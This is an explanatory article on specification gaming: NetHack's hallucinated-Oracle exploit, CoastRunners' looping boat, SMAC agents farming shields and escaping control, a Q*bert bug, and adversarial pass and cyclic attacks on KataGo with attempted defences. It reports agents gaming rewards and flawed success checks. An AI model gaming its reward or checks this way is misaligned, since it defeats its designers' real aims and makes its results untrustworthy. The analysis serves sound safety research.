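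1. The agent stays alive on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate.
3. During the hallucination, the game displays monsters as random other creatures. The agent gets next to a monster and, unusually, doesn't attack it.
4. The display keeps changing, and eventually it shows that monster as the Oracle.
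5. NLE registers a success and pays out the reward.

The last step works because of how NLE checks for success. D'Oro explains in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that the code tests whether the Oracle's symbol appears on the map in a square near the hero's. It doesn't test which creature is actually there.

A reader of D'Oro's post objected that the trick should hardly ever work. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so if each is equally likely to appear, the chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in $n$ changes of the display is

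$$1-\left(\frac{384}{385}\right)^{n}.$$

This reaches 30% only at $n=137$. A beginner's hero is unlikely to survive 137 turns beside a monster without fighting back.

After publication, one of the paper's two lead authors looked at the agent again and found that pressing Enter makes the game pick new hallucinations without any game time passing, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. The agent could stand still and press Enter until the Oracle appeared. The paper doesn't mention this and describes surviving the encounter as a matter of luck. The effect of pressing Enter is a hidden rule, like Minecraft's recipe book, because the list of actions doesn't indicate what the key does when the hero is hallucinating.

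### Two rewards that seemed harmless apart

D'Oro calls the trick wireheading, a term for when an agent interferes with the signal its reward depends on. Klissarov and colleagues call the more general pattern "misalignment by composition", in which an agent behaves acceptably when trained on either of two rewards alone but misbehaves when trained on their sum.

An example with invented numbers shows how a sum can do this. Suppose an agent can play in three ways, with the following average rewards per game.

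| Behaviour | Language-model reward | Task reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play carefully on the upper levels | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hallucinate the Oracle | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Rush down to the real Oracle | 40 | 35 | 75 |

Careful play gets the highest language-model reward, and rushing down to the real Oracle gets the highest task reward. Both behaviors are acceptable. Hallucinating ranks second on each reward but first on their sum, so a designer who tested the rewards separately would see nothing wrong with either.

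The actual case was probably less balanced. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 10 and the language-model reward by 0.1. One success was therefore worth 500, while a new message with a reward of 1 was worth 0.1. Even a 1% chance of success was worth as much as 50 such messages. With those weights, the agent's behavior depended almost entirely on whether it could find any way to trigger the task reward.

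It's also doubtful that the task reward was harmless by itself. It gives the same 50 points for a hallucinated Oracle as for a real one, and reaching the hallucinated one doesn't require crossing several dangerous levels. An agent that was good enough at searching might have learned the same trick from the task reward alone. The agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on only that reward did no harm because it never triggered the reward and so learned nothing. D'Oro counts this behaviour as aligned, though "incompetent", which seems generous.

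The agent learned from the language-model reward to stay alive for thousands of turns. Without that skill, it would rarely have been alive when a yellow mold appeared. The reward may also have helped more directly. The messages it rewarded most included prompts about whether to eat a corpse, which could have encouraged the agent to try corpses in general. Klissarov and colleagues didn't test this.

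So the loophole was in the task reward, and the other reward made the agent able to reach it. "Misalignment by composition" fairly describes what the researchers saw in training, but the case doesn't show that adding two sound rewards creates a fault neither had, and the table shows only that this is possible.

The outcome also depended on seemingly minor details of the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt for Llama 2, keeping the meaning nearly the same. The new version called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for comments on uncertainty, and mentioned improvement towards the goal. An agent trained on the resulting preferences went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. On the score task, the two prompts produced no significant difference, so a designer who compared them only there would have concluded that the wording was unimportant. With only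 two prompts, the comparison can't show which change in wording mattered or how often other wordings would lead to the trick.

### Was it just a badly written check?

The whole episode was arguably caused by a mistake in NLE's code. The check tested for a symbol on the screen when it should have tested for a character in the game, and the agent did what the code rewarded. The mistake is also easy to fix. Klissarov and colleagues made a version of the task called "oracle-sober", in which success counts only if the hero isn't hallucinating. The agent trained on both rewards still solved it, though less often than the original task.

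The check was certainly wrong, but it had been in use since 2020 and nobody had reported the problem. Every agent that researchers tried on the task failed almost completely, so there were hardly any successes, real or false, that could have revealed the flaw.

A rough calculation shows how easily testing can miss such a fault when the agent is weak. Suppose the trick has four independent parts: surviving until a mold appears, killing it, eating it, and standing beside another monster long enough. An agent that manages each part 5% of the time completes the trick in $0.05^4$ of its games, or about six in a million, so it would almost certainly never trigger the false success in the 1,000 test games that Küttler and colleagues recommend. With identical code, an agent that manages each part 75% of the time completes the trick in $0.75^4$ of its games, or 32%, and would trigger the false success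 about 320 times.

The percentages are invented, but one of Klissarov and colleagues' results fits the same pattern. They repeated the Oracle experiment using preferences from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 instead of the 70-billion-parameter version. The agent trained on the largest model's preferences reached the Oracle much more consistently than the others. Its successes in this task came mainly from hallucinating, so the better language model apparently produced an agent that was better at the exploit.

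Earlier tests therefore showed only that weak agents didn't exploit the check, which is almost no evidence that a stronger agent won't. Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers should never assume an environment is free of reward hacks, because a more capable search may find one that previous methods missed. This advice is hard to follow literally, since nobody can prove that a game as complicated as NetHack has no further loopholes. But a designer can ask whether the agent could meet each condition in a success check without doing the task. Someone who knew about hallucination could have answered that question for the Oracle's symbol in 2020.

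People discovered the fault by watching the games. The success rate alone looked like a breakthrough, and *Motif* presents its result on the Oracle task as the first real progress without expert demonstrations. The oracle-sober experiment supports a weaker form of that claim, and Klissarov and colleagues had a reason to run it only because they had already seen their agent eating mold on the first level.

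## Points without end in CoastRunners, StarCraft II and Q*bert

The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle found a way to trigger a false success. Agents in three other games found a source of points that never ran out. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the source was a group of targets that reappeared after the boat hit them. In StarCraft II, it was the enemy's shields, which recharge, and in Q\*bert, a 1980s arcade game, it was a bug.

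### The boat that never finished

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, though someone who races normally will hit plenty of targets. Researchers at OpenAI assumed that an agent's score would also reflect how well it raced, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games.

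OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the CoastRunners agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and circled there, timing its turns to knock them over just as they reappeared. The agent repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

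Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it on Universe, its own software for training and measuring agents.

Besides comparing the agent with human players, Clark and Amodei make the stronger claim that circling earned more than anyone could earn by completing the course in the normal way. If so, finishing was the worse option under the agent's reward, and more training would only have made it better at circling. The post doesn't give the scores or the number of training runs, so readers can't tell how often an agent trained this way would end up in the lagoon.

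### Why a small reward can beat a big one

How much less a later reward counts depends on a number called the discount factor, $\gamma$. At 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its value for each step the agent has to wait. Suppose a boat can collect 1 point now and another every 10 steps for as long as it keeps circling. The whole stream is worth

$$1+\gamma^{10}+\gamma^{20}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{10}}=\frac{1}{1-0.9044}\approx 10.5.$$

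Now suppose the boat could head for a finishing line 50 steps away and collect 10 points there. That is worth

$$10\times 0.99^{50}\approx 6.1.$$

So the boat should circle, even though finishing gives ten times as many points as hitting a single target. Ten steps later it faces the same choice with the same rewards, so it should circle again, and it never leaves the loop.

A different discount factor wouldn't help. A low one makes the distant prize almost worthless, while one close to 1 lets the points from the loop add up almost without limit. The prize is worth the most relative to the loop at a discount factor of about 0.982, but even there the loop is worth 6.0 points and the prize only 4.0.

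A larger reward for finishing would help, but a designer who hasn't noticed the lagoon has no reason to set it above 10 points. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to exceed 17 points for finishing to be worth more than looping. If a more skilful agent could complete the loop in 5 steps instead of 10, the loop would be worth about 20 points and the reward for finishing would have to be almost 34.

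### Shields that grow back

OpenAI used the score that CoastRunners already had. In StarCraft II, the researchers wrote the reward themselves.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side and sees only what is near that soldier. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, controls the other side. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

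SMAC has an optional reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. This matches the aim exactly, but agents can hardly learn from it in most of the battles. The default reward therefore also gives points for progress. In Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments, agents received 1 point for each unit of damage they dealt, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. The researchers then scaled the rewards so that a team could collect at most about 20 per battle.

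This works as intended if damage is permanent, but soldiers of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields on top of their health. An attacker has to remove the shield before it can hurt the soldier, and the shield recharges if the soldier takes no new damage for a while. Samvelyan recalls, in an account that Dharna and colleagues published, that the reward also counted damage to shields. The agents repeatedly let the shields recharge and shot them down again instead of killing the soldiers when they had the chance.

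One SMAC battle shows how much reward this could yield. Three agents control Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and fight five Zealots, which attack at close range. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), a Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. The available reward is then as follows.

| Source | Points | After scaling to 20 |
|---|---|---|
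| Removing all the Zealots' health | 500 | 10 |
| Removing all their shields once | 250 | 5 |
| Killing all five | 50 | 1 |
| Winning the battle | 200 | 4 |

Each time all five shields recharge, another 250 points become available, as many as the agents get for killing all five Zealots and winning the battle combined.

Suppose the Zealots have lost their shields and are each one shot from death. The agents can finish the battle now for about 250 points. Or they can back off, wait for the shields to recharge, shoot the shields down again for 250 points, and then face the same choice. Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which halves the value of a reward delayed by 69 steps. Waiting therefore earns more discounted reward if a full cycle takes fewer than 69 steps and the Stalkers can survive. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lightweight version of the benchmark, notes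 that a team's total can exceed the supposed maximum of 20 because health and shields regenerate.

The default reward also did little to discourage long battles. According to *UneVEn* (2020), SMAC's designers deliberately left out any penalty for losing units, which made the battles easier to learn. An agent that prolongs a fight and loses a Stalker therefore receives no direct penalty, although it loses whatever reward that Stalker might have earned later.

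### Agents that unlearned how to win

Samvelyan's account is first-hand but includes no measurements. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides better evidence. It introduces a training method called MA-Trace and tests it on 14 SMAC battles. MA-Trace mastered all except the one with three Stalkers and five Zealots.

After a short period of training, the agents won almost every time. Later in training, their average reward rose quickly, but their win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers attributed this to the agents discovering that they could earn more reward by keeping the enemy alive.

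This is stronger evidence than the CoastRunners lagoon because the same agents had already learned to win, so the later drop in wins can't be explained by the battle being too hard for them. The training curve also shows that the proxy reward and the win rate rose together at first and then diverged. Anyone who stopped training early would have had a good team and seen no sign of a problem.

It is less clear why this happened in this battle and not in the others with Protoss enemies, but it is probably because Stalkers win by kiting, which means shooting, retreating when the Zealots come close, and shooting again. SMAC's designers intended the battle to teach this technique. Kiting also lets the agents break off the fight, and the enemy's shields need such a break to recharge. They have less chance to recover when both armies are locked in close combat.

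Samvelyan and colleagues had trouble with the same battle. Their best method, QMIX, had a median win rate of 31% there after 10 million steps of training, compared with 95% against four Zealots. They suspected that longer battles make it harder for an algorithm to determine which actions mattered. That may be right, but some of their agents could also have been collecting points from shields. The win rate alone doesn't show whether a team is weak or stalling, so someone would have to compare it with the reward or watch the battles.

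Dharna and colleagues mention a patch for the shield exploit but don't describe it. MA-Trace's agents still found the exploit two years after the benchmark's release. Subtracting points when the enemy's shields recharge could fix the problem, because a cycle would then earn nothing overall. But researchers continue to use the original scheme. For example, the experiments in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) include the standard reward from PyMARL, the training software that came with SMAC.

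This problem is less serious than it could be because Samvelyan and colleagues ask researchers to report the share of battles won instead of the reward, so a team that stalls until time runs out gets a bad result. In the NetHack competition, by contrast, the organisers ranked nearly everyone by the same score the agents were collecting.

### Letting the game fight the battle

SMAC's agents also found a way to avoid fighting. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in which the reward kept rising and the team thought training was going well. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took back control of the soldiers and did the fighting.

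The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary, so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

Foerster says that these experiments had no reward shaping, meaning no extra points for damage or kills. The agents presumably learned from wins and losses alone, so the reward matched the real goal. By a simple estimate, leaving the area would still have been attractive. An untrained team that loses every battle averages −1. If the built-in AI controls both armies and they are equally strong, each side should win about half the time, for an average of about 0. The agents could get this improvement just by moving in the right direction, whereas learning to fight as a team takes far longer.

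The two StarCraft accounts seem to differ on which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues place the escape after the patch for the shield exploit, but Foerster places it in the first experiments without shaping. Perhaps the team tried the shaped reward first, or perhaps one account has the order wrong. The evidence therefore doesn't really establish the lesson Dharna and colleagues draw, that the agents moved on to exploiting the simulator after losing their first trick, though the order makes little difference to how either exploit worked.

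In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle soldier that is attacked fights back without an order. As another precaution, Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the agents' side in the published benchmark by creating copies of the soldiers that never respond on their own. Otherwise an agent could have collected reward for dealing damage while standing still.

### The Q\*bert bug

In Q\*bert, the player's character hops around a pyramid of cubes, and each cube changes colour when the character lands on it. Once all the cubes have changed, the player moves on to the next level.

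Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, wanted to know whether a simple algorithm from the 1970s could compete with newer ones on eight Atari games. Their algorithm, an evolution strategy, doesn't work out which actions led to a reward. It starts with a neural network of about 1.7 million random numbers and then repeats three steps:

1. It makes 798 copies of the network and changes the numbers in each one slightly at random.
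2. Each copy plays one game.
3. It averages the 50 copies with the highest scores, giving more weight to the best ones, and uses the result as the next network.

One of the resulting agents completed the first level of Q\*bert and then began to jump from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level. The cubes started to blink, and the score rose quickly to almost a million points before the researchers' limit of 25,000 steps ended the game. The researchers reported this as a bug but had no explanation for it and did not report which jumps set it off.

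The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably. The researchers tested the finished network in 30 games, and it scored low in 22 of them. The network always chose the action it rated highest, so the games differed only in how long the agent had to wait at the start, which varied at random up to 30 steps. Triggering the bug therefore seems to depend on precise timing.

The algorithm also did not find the bug in every training run. In the main results, its three runs on Q\*bert ended with average scores of about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100, and only the first is high enough to include games that used the bug. Eight games at about 970,000 points and 22 at about 6,000 would produce almost exactly the average and spread that Chrabaszcz and colleagues report for the first run.

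The training method probably explains why such an unreliable trick survived. Each copy played only one game, so a copy that triggered the bug once ranked at or near the top of its generation, even if it would rarely have done so again. Only this rank determined how much a copy contributed to the next network. With the weights that Chrabaszcz and colleagues used, the best copy contributed about 8%, whether it won by ten points or by a million.

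The average is also misleading about the algorithm. In most of its games, the agent that averaged 263,000 points on Q\*bert probably scored less than the rival method, an evolution strategy from OpenAI. The rival's best run averaged 12,775 points, so comparing averages makes the older algorithm look 20 times better. A few enormous scores hide how badly the agent usually did, whereas an average over the month would have hidden the NetHack agent's failure on only a few days.

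### A second loop in the same game

The algorithm also found a way to collect points in Q\*bert without using a bug. An enemy follows the player's character around the pyramid. The agent learned to wait until the enemy was right next to it and then jump off the edge, and the enemy jumped after it. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so the agent kept repeating the jump instead of finishing the level.

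In Alien, another of the eight games, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, went to where enemies appear, and killed them for points as they arrived. But it couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out.

The algorithm's failure in Seaquest, a submarine game, suggests that it is not especially good at finding loopholes. Its agents dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died because they did not respond to their falling oxygen supply. This is poor play even by the game's score, and an algorithm that searched better would presumably learn to come up for air. A better search would not have changed the boat's behaviour in CoastRunners, because the boat was already earning more points than it could by racing.

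### Which version of Q\*bert has the bug?

The agent played the version for the Atari 2600, a home console, not the original arcade game. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reports that Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, said the agent's game didn't look right, but that he wouldn't expect the arcade version to behave the same way. Davis also said he wasn't familiar with the home version's code. The bug is therefore unlikely to exist in the arcade game, but this is an expert's guess, and nobody in the article had tested it.

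It isn't certain that the bug exists on a real Atari 2600 either. Researchers run these old games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console and can have faults of its own. One player commenting on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) suspected the emulator because so many people had played the 2600 version extensively without seeing anything like it. Another commenter blamed a bad port, but neither offered any evidence.

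The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because human players could easily have missed the bug for decades. Even after training on a huge number of games, the agent triggered it in only 8 games out of 30, and it did so by jumping around a finished level in a way that no person would have a reason to try. In *ai beats qbert in all new way* (2018), a thread that LS650 started on a forum for Atari players, another member suggested trying to reproduce the behaviour on real hardware. Because the agent's play depends only on what the screen shows, researchers could record its joystick movements from a successful game and feed them to a console with the same timing. If the cubes blinked, the fault would be in the game. If they didn't, the emulator would be the most likely cause, although a small difference in timing could also keep the bug from appearing.

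None of this mattered to the agent, because the only version of Q\*bert it had played was the emulator's, faults included.

### Where the loopholes came from

The makers of CoastRunners designed its targets to reappear, and any player can see it happen. The same is true of the extra life in Q\*bert. Since neither feature is a bug that can be fixed, a researcher who wants the CoastRunners boat to race has to stop using the score as the reward or add something to it.

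Recharging shields are also a normal part of StarCraft II. In an ordinary match they can't be exploited this way, because a player gains nothing by letting the enemy recover. They became a loophole when researchers added a reward for damage. Neither the game's rules nor the reward looks wrong on its own. To find the problem before training, someone would have had to check whether each source of points could replenish.

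Asking that question would have exposed the lagoon as well, but it wouldn't have helped with the blinking cubes. No description of Q\*bert mentions them, and the researchers couldn't explain them even after watching the agent's games. The only practical way to find such a bug is to have something play the game many times and then investigate any score that seems too high. Some developers now use agents to search for bugs. Fixing the Q\*bert bug would mean changing the game or the emulator, which would make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

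### Did the agents do anything wrong?

A Slashdot commenter objected to the word "cheats" in the headline, arguing that the Q\*bert agent was "winning according to the rules as discovered by the AI". On this view, the agent played well because it got the high score the researchers told it to get, and if that was the wrong aim, the mistake was theirs. Another commenter pointed out that speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, also look for and use glitches.

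This seems right as a judgement of the agents, because none of them had any information about what else the researchers wanted. It is also consistent with the term "specification gaming", which doesn't imply that the agent did anything wrong.

How much of the objection remains depends on the game. It is strongest for Q\*bert, because researchers compare algorithms by their scores in the game, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues set out to get high scores. Their agent did what it was trained to do, and they presented the bug as an interesting discovery. The result is misleading only if someone reads 263,000 points as a measure of how well the agent plays Q\*bert.

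OpenAI had included CoastRunners in its benchmark to measure racing performance, but the agent was rewarded for its score. The boat never finished the race, yet its score, 20% above the human average, would have counted as an excellent result in that benchmark.

The objection doesn't work for the shield exploit, because SMAC's stated aim is to win battles, and MA-Trace's agents won fewer of them after they learned to collect points from shields.

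A strategy can surprise researchers without being a case of gaming, as another SMAC battle shows. Six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, which are weaker but can surround them. The designers expected the Zealots to block a narrow passage so that only a few enemies could attack at once. In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, one or two Zealots instead drew most of the enemies away and died, while the others hid in a corner. The remaining Zerglings moved to the far side of the map and waited, and the hidden group attacked them from behind and killed them one by one. This won the battle, and the researchers had no reason to forbid it.

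Dharna and colleagues reply that experienced researchers expect most reward functions to have loopholes. The objection is therefore weakest where it suggests that a more careful person would have chosen the right aim. They also point out that the reward can't be judged separately from the game. If CoastRunners had no lagoon, or if its targets stood in slightly different places, the same score might have produced a boat that raced. In SMAC, for example, MA-Trace's agents used the same reward in 14 battles and learned to win 13.

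## How scoring rules and encircled groups defeat superhuman Go programs

Choosing the right reward is easier in Go than in CoastRunners or StarCraft II, because the designer wants the program to win and it can learn from wins and losses. Go programs trained by self-play are now far stronger than any human professional, but researchers have beaten one of the best in two ways that an amateur could easily have prevented. One depends on how the rules count stones at the end of the game, and the other on a shape that rarely arises when the program plays itself.

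### Capturing, passing and counting

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player can also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under one common method of counting, each player then gets a point for every stone of theirs on the board and every empty point that only their stones surround. White gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second.

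Go games often end with dead stones on the board, which are stones that could not escape capture if play continued. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee. Programs usually skip this step and use Tromp-Taylor rules, under which every stone left on the board counts. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player.

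The two methods can produce different winners from the same position. For example, suppose that on a 5-by-5 board without komi, Black's stones fill the third column and White's fill the fourth. Black has the ten points in the first two columns, and White has the five in the last. White also has one dead stone in a corner of Black's area.

| | Human scoring | Tromp-Taylor scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Black's stones | 5 | 5 |
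| Black's empty points | 10 | 0 |
| White's stones | 5 | 6 |
| White's empty points | 5 | 5 |
| Result | Black wins 15–10 | White wins 11–5 |

Under Tromp-Taylor rules the corner stone stays on the board, and the nine empty points around it border both colours, so Black scores nothing for them. Black could have avoided this by using two moves to capture the stone before passing. Those moves would not have lowered Black's score, because a stone is worth as much as the empty point it fills.

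### Training an opponent for KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu created in 2019. Its neural network evaluates a position by estimating the chance of winning and giving a probability for each possible next move. KataGo can choose a move directly from these probabilities, or it can first search by trying out continuations and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. In 2022, the strongest version played about as well as a top-100 European player with no search, and at 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any human.

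In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, one meant only to beat a particular agent, against this version. The adversary started as a small network of random numbers and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. In self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict both sides' moves, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could query that network but not see the numbers inside it, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

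An adversary that starts as a random network would lose every game against a strong KataGo and have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against older, weaker versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they gave KataGo more search.

### The pass attack

Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves stones scattered through the rest, which KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. As in the 5-by-5 example, KataGo gets no points for the empty regions that touch the adversary's stones. Without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games.

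In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last stone, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and its lead at 134.5 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The same adversary then lost all 1,600 games.

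Even an untrained program could exploit KataGo's tendency to pass too early. A version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed whenever that would win.

Even a little search makes the pass attack much less effective. At 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. A slower method that also simulated KataGo's search raised it to 88%, but won only 8% of games at 16 visits. Search probably helps because even a short one can include the opponent's answering pass, after which the software counts the board.

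### A loss on a technicality?

Under human scoring, KataGo would have won games like these easily, because the scattered stones were dead. By that standard, the adversary exploited a quirk in the scoring rules rather than a weakness in KataGo's play. Some people also suspected that KataGo had learned, or been set up, to pass as humans do when the game is clearly over.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its training varied the rules from game to game and gave the network the current rule set as an input, so the scoring rule was not a hidden context like NetHack's moon. The version of Tromp-Taylor they used appeared in that training at least as often as any other rule set. They had also switched off KataGo's optional features for human-like passing.

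Their version was also slightly more lenient than the original. Before counting, the software removed enemy stones from any area surrounded by a group that would survive even if its owner always passed. This wouldn't have helped Black in the 5-by-5 example, because if Black always passed, White could fill the first two columns and capture Black's wall.

The reply shows that the losses were legitimate, but they are still weak evidence about how well KataGo understands Go. A strong human who forgot which scoring method was in use could make the same mistake. The first version of the paper, from November 2022, contained only the pass attack, so the objection was partly justified then. The second version added an attack that captures a large group of living stones, which makes KataGo lose under any scoring method.

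### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues found this attack by repeating the training against the KataGo that could no longer pass early. It took far more work, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The resulting adversary usually wins like this:

1. It places a small group that looks dead in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
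3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and started to surround KataGo's ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

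Search protected KataGo much less against this attack than against the pass attack. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, although each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

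More search helps KataGo find the right move. The expert picked ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight. But the final adversary, which had trained against more search, set traps that took longer to play out. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the last chance to escape came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less. In five positions from games the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

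The adversary is a poor player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Most amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so its wins can't come from general skill.

### People can use it too

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and played it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that the researchers had not set up. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, lost to Pelrine even when they searched with 100,000 visits per move.

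The trained adversary was much less successful against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One likely reason is that its search still predicted KataGo's replies, and the other programs often replied differently. A person who understands the plan can adjust it. The weakness is not specific to KataGo, since other players later used cyclic attacks to beat both of these programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

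### How a ring misleads the network

Wu suggested that KataGo greatly overestimated the safety of a ring because it counted the same liberties several times. Its network at the time was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points and passed the result to the next layer. To evaluate a long group, the network had to pass information along the chain of stones. In a ring, that information could travel all the way round to where it started, and the network may have had no way to detect that it had already counted those liberties.

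Experiments by Wang and colleagues support part of this explanation. The researchers took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, leaving the score, the best move and the safety of every group nearly the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently, which is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the misjudgement. This doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice, since another error triggered by rings could produce the same result.

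### Three attempts at a defence

A person who knows about the attack can stop it by capturing the small inner group before the adversary captures the ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a Go program could learn to do the same. They tried three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

In December 2022 Wu spent several hours preparing ring positions, and KataGo began playing about 0.08% of its self-play games from them. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

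Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries that beat the December 2023 version of KataGo. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversaries' games to KataGo's training. By May, one adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third adversary, which captured larger rings and won 75% of its games.

The adversary that had won 91% exploited a different weakness, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack because KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the board so that the blocked recapture brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained with superko, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule made illegal.

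While training for this attack, the adversary began prolonging games until they reached the limit of 900 moves, at which point the software scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it could learn to stall while it was temporarily ahead, so they started to count these games as losses, with a reward of −1. The share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. A crushing defeat in a finished game could bring a reward as low as −1.35, so the adversary could still lose less by stalling. It stopped stalling altogether when the researchers lowered the reward for these games to −1.6.

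For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued alternating for nine rounds. In the defence rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final program won all but a few percent of its games against the adversaries from its training.

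The defended program did less well against new adversaries. An adversary from one more round of training won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A second adversary, which never played the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore gave partial protection. It also made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go, where it lost 66% of games to the version of KataGo it started from.

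Finding attacks was the expensive part. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

A transformer trained to play Go had the same weakness. Transformers let distant parts of the board exchange information directly, which might have helped if Wu is right that the problem is information travelling round the ring. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top humans. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

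Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost on 13-by-13 boards, where information has a shorter distance to travel, so a lack of depth is a less convincing explanation for its losses. They acknowledge that a deeper transformer might do better.

| Program | Visits per move | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 47% | 13% |
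| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | cyclic, no access to earlier rounds | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | cyclic, tenth adversary in the series | 59% | 26% |
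| After nine rounds | 65,536 | cyclic, tenth adversary in the series | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | cyclic | 78% | 467% |

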